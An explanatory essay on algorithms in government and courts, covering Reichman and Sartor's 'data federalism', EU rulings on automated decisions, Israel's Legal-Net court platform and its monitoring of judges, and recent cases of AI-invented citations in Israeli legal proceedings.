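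However, a single data store is a more attractive target for hackers. It also gives great power to whoever controls it, and a government that wanted to favour its supporters or harass its critics would have all the data it needed in one place. Reichman and Sartor therefore apply the reasoning behind the separation of powers to information and call the result "data federalism". Each agency keeps its own data. An agency that wants another's data must justify the request and pass a check before receiving it, and others monitor the sharing as it happens and review it afterwards.

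If the welfare office wanted tax records to look for fraud, data federalism might require it to name the scheme and the claimants involved. It would then get the claimants' declared income but not their medical deductions. A reviewer could later check the log for misuse, such as an official looking up a neighbour.

These limits make access slower and monitoring more expensive, as Reichman and Sartor admit, and the technical systems have to record enough for a review to be effective. They thought in 2021 that this field was underdeveloped. Their sketch also doesn't specify who would conduct the review. If the reviewer answers to the same minister as both agencies, the separation is mainly formal. Citizens may also lose out, for example when a grant arrives late because one office couldn't see information another already had.

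### A state that regulates itself

The state also has to find out whether an algorithm breaks the law. Reichman and Sartor suggest that it could use other algorithms to detect whether a system relies on forbidden criteria or pursues an illegal outcome. They think this is difficult but perhaps feasible. The state would need qualified staff with an incentive to follow up on what they find, and courts might need new procedures for investigating software.

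The COMPAS dispute is a useful test of the idea. ProPublica never had the formula, but it was able to compare scores with later arrests because Florida's open-records laws gave it both. Barenstein then caught ProPublica's mistake because the journalists had published their data. So an auditor can learn a lot without the source code, but needs the records of what happened to people.

Reichman and Sartor list the ordinary tools of regulation. A state can require companies to share certain information with regulators and other information with customers. It can license algorithms that meet a standard, such as protecting privacy by design. It can adjust civil and criminal liability, tax opacity or subsidise explainability, and use insurance to make risky behaviour expensive. They add that the term "deregulation" is misleading, because people who are harmed can usually still sue. Facebook, for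 example, sued the Israeli spyware company NSO over malicious software planted through its platform.

This is more a list of tools than a plan. A tax on opacity needs a way to measure opacity, and they don't offer one. Most of these tools also suit companies better than governments. Taxing a ministry only moves public money between accounts, and any damages it pays also come from public money. For the state's own systems, courts, auditors and open records probably matter more.

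The state also has a conflict of interest, because a government that wants algorithms to speed up its decisions is a poor judge of how tightly to restrict them. Reichman and Sartor's call for policy-making that takes account of both the wish for speed and the need for restrictions is vague.

Reichman had examined a similar conflict with Eldar Haber, another Haifa law professor. *The User, the Superuser, and the Regulator* (2020) deals with digital defence, attack and surveillance rather than automated decisions about citizens. As a user, a ministry depends on software companies like any other customer. As a "superuser", the state belongs to a small group able to attack, defend or spy on networks on a scale that affects almost everyone else. As a regulator, it faces users who want protection and superusers, including some of its own agencies, who want exemptions in return for cooperating.

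These roles conflict, for example, when a common operating system has a flaw. A ministry that uses the system wants the flaw fixed, while an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret and exploit it. The regulator that should insist on the repair belongs to the same government as both. The article, whose subtitle refers to a "functional separation of powers", makes preliminary recommendations for easing the tension between the roles.

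### The law as it stands

European law already sets some limits on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and automation authorised by legislation that includes suitable safeguards. Reichman and Sartor read the last exception as a legality requirement, meaning that a public authority can automate such decisions only if legislation authorises it.

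The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an agency could have a clerk approve every output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning would seem to apply when a public office nearly always follows a score. The ruling wouldn't have directly helped a defendant like Loomis in Europe, because a separate EU directive governs data in criminal justice.

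In February 2025 the same court decided what people can learn about automated decisions, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. No such review was available to Loomis. Like Reichman and Sartor, the court doubted the value of technical detail, but it required an explanation of how the system used the data, while they emphasise whether the decision had legal grounds.

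The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned some forms of social scoring, including scores that lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It has also banned predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. That ban might not cover a tool like COMPAS, which draws heavily on criminal history. For "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, the Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register their use of the system and assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

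Israel's government took a lighter approach in its 2023 AI policy, preferring sector regulators and non-binding principles to one general statute. Israeli courts have had to work with older public law. The clearest example is the District Court ruling in *Berger v. State of Israel*, which the law firm Gornitzky summarized in *Israeli Court Criticizes Predictive AI Output for Being Unexplainable and Unjustifiable* (2023). The firm dates the ruling to September 2022 but reported in December 2023 that publication had only recently become possible.

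The Israeli Police ran a system at Ben-Gurion Airport that combined several databases to list passengers who were supposedly likely to be carrying drugs, and officers detained and searched people on the list. At trial, the police could name the data that went into the system, but nobody from the police could explain how it chose passengers, how much weight it gave each item, or why some of the data was relevant to drugs. The system had started as a pilot several years earlier. Nobody had ever ended the pilot or updated the software, and it was unclear whether anyone had checked that it worked. The judge worried that these searches might be arbitrary and unlawful, and might violate passengers' rights to privacy and equality.

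Police officers carried out all those searches, so humans were involved after the prediction was made, but the officers could give no reason for searching a passenger other than the list.

In Israel, anyone can demand a written explanation of a decision that a state authority made about them, and the authority must provide it within 45 days. They can also generally inspect the information that a database holds on them. *Why did the computer do this to me?*, a guide for the public by the University of Haifa's Law, Technology and Cyber Legal Clinic and the Movement for Freedom of Information in Israel, sets out these rights. It is less clear whether people can find out how an algorithm used in the decision works. According to the guide, the Supreme Court has not ruled unequivocally on whether the freedom of information law applies to the state's use of algorithms.

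## Computers in the courts: case management and predicted judgments

Judges in Israel's magistrate and district courts, which handle most of the country's litigation, do nearly all their work in Legal-Net, an online platform for running the courts. It shows them their task lists, and the rules require them to write their decisions in it rather than on their own computers. Lawyers log in with a smart card to file motions, and each side can see whether the other has opened a document. The Supreme Court and the religious courts don't use Legal-Net.

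Legal-Net, as Reichman studied it, is a case management system that keeps the calendar, tracks every file and measures how long judges take. It does not decide cases, produce risk scores as COMPAS does, or predict who will win. Reichman, Sagy and Balaban argue in *From a Panacea to a Panopticon* that case management alone is enough to change what judges do.

They reconstructed the system's history from documents and ten semi-structured interviews, which follow prepared topics but leave room for others. Between 2014 and 2016 they interviewed court administrators, designers of the system, several former directors of courts and a former head of the bar association's computing committee. Some interviewees were judges, but the group had mostly built or run the system, and the researchers did not interview a sample of the ordinary judges who had to work in it.

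The article's figures for 2017 come from an interview in November 2016. Legal-Net had about 3,900 registered users inside the court system, and some 2,700 of them logged in on an average day. It was also connected to 14,000 law offices. Lawyers filed about 75% of their requests electronically, though only half of all submissions arrived that way.

### How Legal-Net came about

In the early 1990s the Administration of Courts, which runs the judiciary's daily business, had no reliable count of its cases. Clerks kept handwritten ledgers, sometimes in pencil, and the central computer recorded little more than when a case opened and closed. By the late 1990s that computer was crashing regularly. Officials turned to better technology because they saw no other way to cope with the number of cases, and they considered it a neutral tool. Reichman and colleagues call this the administrative attitude.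 They also identify structural, managerial and value-based attitudes, but only in hindsight, since nobody planned the system's development in these terms.

A stopgap system then began producing monthly reports on each judge's productivity. Chief Justice Aharon Barak and the director of courts summoned judges whose reports were weak. Many judges resented this, and some officials took the resentment as a sign that judges needed firmer management.

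Dan Arbel, who became director in 1998, wanted technology to supply it. This was the structural attitude, which treats software as a way to confine people to set courses of action. In July 2000 the Administration invited bids for a single system that would digitise the entire judiciary at once. The planned software could have prevented judges from opening any other work until they finished an overdue task. In 2001 a courtroom in Ramla began testing fully digital hearings, with scanned evidence and video recordings of testimony.

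The plan failed. Judges disliked it, and the technology wasn't ready. Even the judge who ran the Ramla courtroom found that it distracted from judging. Only one company bid for the contract, at a higher price than the Administration had estimated, partly because nobody had worked out in detail what the system would have to do. The Administration rejected the bid, and the Ramla trial ended in late 2002.

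After that, the designers worked on one module at a time. To write proper specifications, they had to ask judges, clerks and managers about their daily work. Reichman and colleagues think this gave these groups a sense of belonging to one organisation. In this managerial attitude, technology is a shared space for coordinating people with different needs.

Boaz Okon, a judge who joined the design team around 2003 and later succeeded Arbel, introduced the value-based attitude. He and Barak wanted the system to serve principles such as transparency and access to justice. Barak also had a practical motive. He expected that if everyone could see the caseload, the public and the Finance Ministry would realise that judges were overworked and needed more money. Okon knew that forcing judges would probably fail again, so the new design relied on information and on judges' concern for their reputations.

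It also relied on business process management, a method that companies such as Toyota use to split production into steps and time each one. Okon spent hundreds of hours breaking Israel's civil procedures and its main criminal ones into 48 standard stages, from which the designers could assemble any typical case. For each stage, the software stores the possible next steps and an expected duration, which comes from legislation or the designers' estimates.

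The launch went badly. Judges of all ages objected, and the courts' typists went on strike because they feared for their jobs. In the pilot court, the president had to sit with the clerks and back up the system by hand. But the old system could no longer be maintained, so after eleven weeks the Administration began extending Legal-Net to other courts.

### Alerts, and who can see them

Suppose a judge has heard the closing arguments in a contract dispute, and the time set for the judgment runs out. Legal-Net's designers built three levels of alert for this:

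- A notice appears in the judge's own workspace.
- If the task is still unfinished a month later, an alert also goes to the person who supervises the judge, usually the president of the court.
- Senior judges can view all the pending assignments of the judges and clerks under them.

The system was milder in practice. According to a member of the design team, the team hid the second level because judges opposed it. As far as Reichman and colleagues know, nobody ever used the third. They don't say whether hiding the second level stopped the alert from reaching the president or only stopped judges from noticing it. Judges may ignore an alert and run the case as they think best, but the system keeps a record of it.

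Under an earlier system in Tel Aviv, judges could put off a deadline by setting a new reminder. The designers of Legal-Net also closed this loophole by making cases move only forward, so a judge can't gain time by reopening the stage for testimony. That seems a sensible defence against delay, but it could also obstruct a judge who has a good reason to hear one more witness.

Even without the alerts, a judge's superiors can look up almost anything, and can compare judges by caseload, by the time each kind of motion takes and by how often each judge grants it. Ordinary judges get detailed statistics on themselves, but only totals for their court or division. They can also see how many cases each colleague has and what stage those cases have reached, but the system logs each lookup. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that a newspaper was entitled to know how many cases were open in the Supreme Court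 and the district courts, how long each had been waiting and which judges were hearing them.

### Pressure on judges

The "panopticon" in the article's title is Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch any inmate. The inmates wouldn't know when they were being watched, so they would behave as if they always were. Reichman and colleagues fear something similar for judges. The figures measure speed but not the quality of judgments. A quick judge who gets an unusually difficult case will look slow, and might press the parties to settle or cut short a stage that deserved more time, even though nobody ordered it.

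This bears on judicial independence because procedure affects who wins. A party who settles under pressure from the judge may get less than a judgment would have awarded. It is a weaker threat to independence than a minister telling a judge how to rule, and some of the conduct it discourages, such as leaving a file untouched for two years, doesn't deserve protection.

Reichman and colleagues have good evidence that judges noticed the monitoring and disliked it, but much less that it changed any decision. They did not compare settlements, appeals or the length of hearings before and after Legal-Net was introduced. Their best support comes from the United States, where William Young and Jordan Singer found that federal judges decided far more pending motions than usual in the two weeks before twice-yearly reporting deadlines. Monitoring therefore affects at least when judges decide, but this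 finding does not establish whether the rushed decisions were worse. Legal-Net's records could help to answer that question, for example by showing whether cases settle unusually often just before a deadline.

Orna Rabinovich-Einy, a scholar of online dispute resolution, wrote more favourably about the system in 2008. Reichman and colleagues report that Rabinovich-Einy expected digital courts to be more efficient for litigants, lawyers and judges, which could give more people access to justice, and welcomed the system's capacity to learn from its own data. They reply that the monitoring must also be taken into account. The two views are compatible, because an alert that gets a file moving helps someone waiting for compensation after an accident a lot, but may also hurry a judge who needed the time.

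Reichman and colleagues also point out that shared data can help judges make their case to their managers, provided the judges can see it. A judge accused of being slow can show that colleagues have half as many cases, and a whole court can use the figures to argue for more staff. At first almost everyone in the judiciary had full access to the figures. Judges themselves then asked for limits to protect their privacy from one another, and so gave up some of the evidence they could have used with their managers.

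The article's other main conclusion is that judging moved from "retail" to "wholesale". Retail judging means doing justice in the case at hand, while wholesale judging means providing a public service, with the emphasis on applying the law smoothly to many cases. Legal-Net fits the wholesale view well, with its stages, expected durations and templates for routine decisions. By the time of the interviews, the Administration was also developing weights for different types of proceeding, so that it could tell judges how much work it expected from them in a given period.

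It is harder to show that Legal-Net caused the shift. Arbel recalled that in the mid-1990s about 400 judges handled 1.2 million cases, or 3,000 each. The number is rough, given the state of the ledgers, but judges with anything like that workload would have had to think about volume whatever software they used. American courts have no single platform as comprehensive as Legal-Net, but according to a review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, they have increasingly used statistical reports and managerial methods over the past half-century. Reichman and colleagues accept that managerial pressure is older than Legal-Net and that judges still care about individual cases. They maintain that the technology brought a change "in kind", but this claim about how judges see their work rests mainly on interviews with people who managed judges.

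Many judges made limited use of the system. The interviewees said that fewer than a sixth of about 800 judges worked only with electronic files. The rest still did some of the work by hand, and many printed most of their trial materials. Reichman and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect discomfort with the new idea of judging, but they also mention small screens and a dislike of novelty, which seem enough to explain the printing. The system also keeps timing a case after a judge prints the file.

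### When 97% of cases go one way

A platform that records how often each judge grants each kind of motion could also help predict what that judge will do next. Reichman and colleagues worry that such profiles would invite manipulation, for instance by lawyers who learn which procedural moves a judge tends to accept. The later chapter, *Algorithms and Regulation*, discusses what happens when the decision-maker sees the prediction.

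Reichman and Sartor give an example from government agencies rather than courts. They write that some agencies now attach a message to a file stating that 97% of similar cases were decided in a particular way. The purpose is reasonable, since officials have limited time and the message helps them separate routine files from those that need attention. A human still makes the decision, but if officials usually follow the message, past practice becomes the rule without anyone having considered whether it should be.

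Suppose, for example, that officials who read every file carefully grant 3 in 100 applications of a certain type. The agency introduces the message, and officials start refusing half the files without reading them properly. If the deserving cases are spread evenly across the files, only 1.5 in 100 now succeed. When the agency updates its software with the new decisions, the refusal rate shown in the message will rise from 97% to 98.5%. The prediction will look more accurate than before, although neither the law nor the applicants have changed. If more officials skip the reading because of the higher figure, it will rise again.

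Reichman and Sartor call this the "petrification" of law, a word they take from Pound. They add that a judge's task is to reach and justify an appropriate decision on the facts and the law, rather than to predict what colleagues would do. Colleagues' decisions still matter for consistency. An applicant refused something that 97% of similar people received would be glad to know the figure, and reliable forecasts might persuade people to settle hopeless disputes. The forecasts were not reliable when Reichman and Sartor were writing, and some studies had "predicted" judgments from the text of the judgments themselves. Better forecasts would make conformity a more serious concern, since officials would have more reason to trust them.

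John Morison and Adam Harkens had argued that automation petrifies the law, because engineers permanently fix its interpretation when they write it into the software. According to a reply in the chapter's notes, which draws on work by Surend Dayal and Peter Johnson about Australian public administration, a written-out interpretation is much easier to find, challenge and change than an unwritten habit shared by two hundred officials. If a housing agency's program treats two months of unpaid rent as too little to qualify for help, a lawyer can identify that rule and argue that it misreads the statute. Once the agency corrects it, every office applies the new version the same day.

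Legal-Net provides some support for this. Its designers had to write down who would receive which alert and who could see whose figures, and judges objected to specific choices and got them changed. But judges have more influence than people applying for housing. The reply also works only where there is a rule to read. A figure of 97% summarises thousands of decisions but contains no reasons for any of them, and if a learning system chose which cases count as similar, the applicant may not be able to dispute even that choice. Reichman and Sartor similarly say that the opacity of machine learning hinders debate about alternative rules.

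### AI in Israeli and other courts

In August 2023 Israel's courts were still exploring the use of AI. Michael Spitzer, the head of the court system, had discussed the idea with an American specialist, as Bandel (2023) reported in *Israel weighs incorporating AI into courts*. Spitzer said AI would not replace judicial discretion, according to JNS's *Israel mulls AI assistance for courts*.

The Administration of Courts has since published an ethics code that tells judges and court staff to assess AI output independently and to check quotations and references against authoritative sources. Israel Desks' *AI-linked legal citations in Israeli court ruling raise scrutiny* describes the code and a Tel Aviv small-claims ruling that appeared soon after it. Several of the ruling's citations of legislation seemed to be inaccurate, altered or unsupported by the statute. This raised suspicion that someone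 had used AI to draft the ruling, but nobody has shown that. The code indicates that the Administration expects judges to use AI, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Israel's Supreme Court also ruled on AI in government in March 2026, in *Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality*, which law.co.il describes in *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026). A father had asked the city to provide transport from home to school for his son, who has a disability. The education department refused, citing a Ministry of Education circular that the AI tool it used to draft the reply had invented. Reichman and Sartor had worried about software that repeats old rules indefinitely, whereas this tool made up a new one. A conscientious official could have caught the mistake by looking for the circular. The court imposed duties to be transparent about the use of AI and to have humans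 oversee its output.

Judges now face the same problem in the documents that people file. *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that the High Court rebuked a lawyer who relied on invented material. In *Ссылка на ChatGPT не освобождает от ответственности* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), a Tel Aviv judge says that more and more people without lawyers submit documents written by AI, with a note asking the court not to penalise them for errors. Legal-Net is still in use, and in June 2026 the Administration of Courts replied to a member of the public who had asked for a way to connect other software to it.

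Courts elsewhere have also moved from using computers to manage files to using them to draft text. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, lists 176 technology tools for courts, mostly European, 51 of them added in 2025. Earlier entries mainly concerned general digitisation, but in 2025 courts increasingly adopted language models for legal research and drafting. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes the risks of AI for judges, gives examples of possible uses, and includes a section on Microsoft's Copilot Chat. *JudgeGPT* (2026), a law journal article on Brazil and two other jurisdictions, describes courts as "quietly integrating" AI into their operations.

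Azerbaijan plans to go further and predict the outcomes of cases (Abdul, 2026, *Azerbaijan plans AI implementation to predict court outcomes and simplify procedures*). The programme would also check whether claims and appeals comply with procedural rules, which is closer to what Legal-Net does. If judges see the forecasts before they rule, they will be in the same position as the official reading the 97% message.
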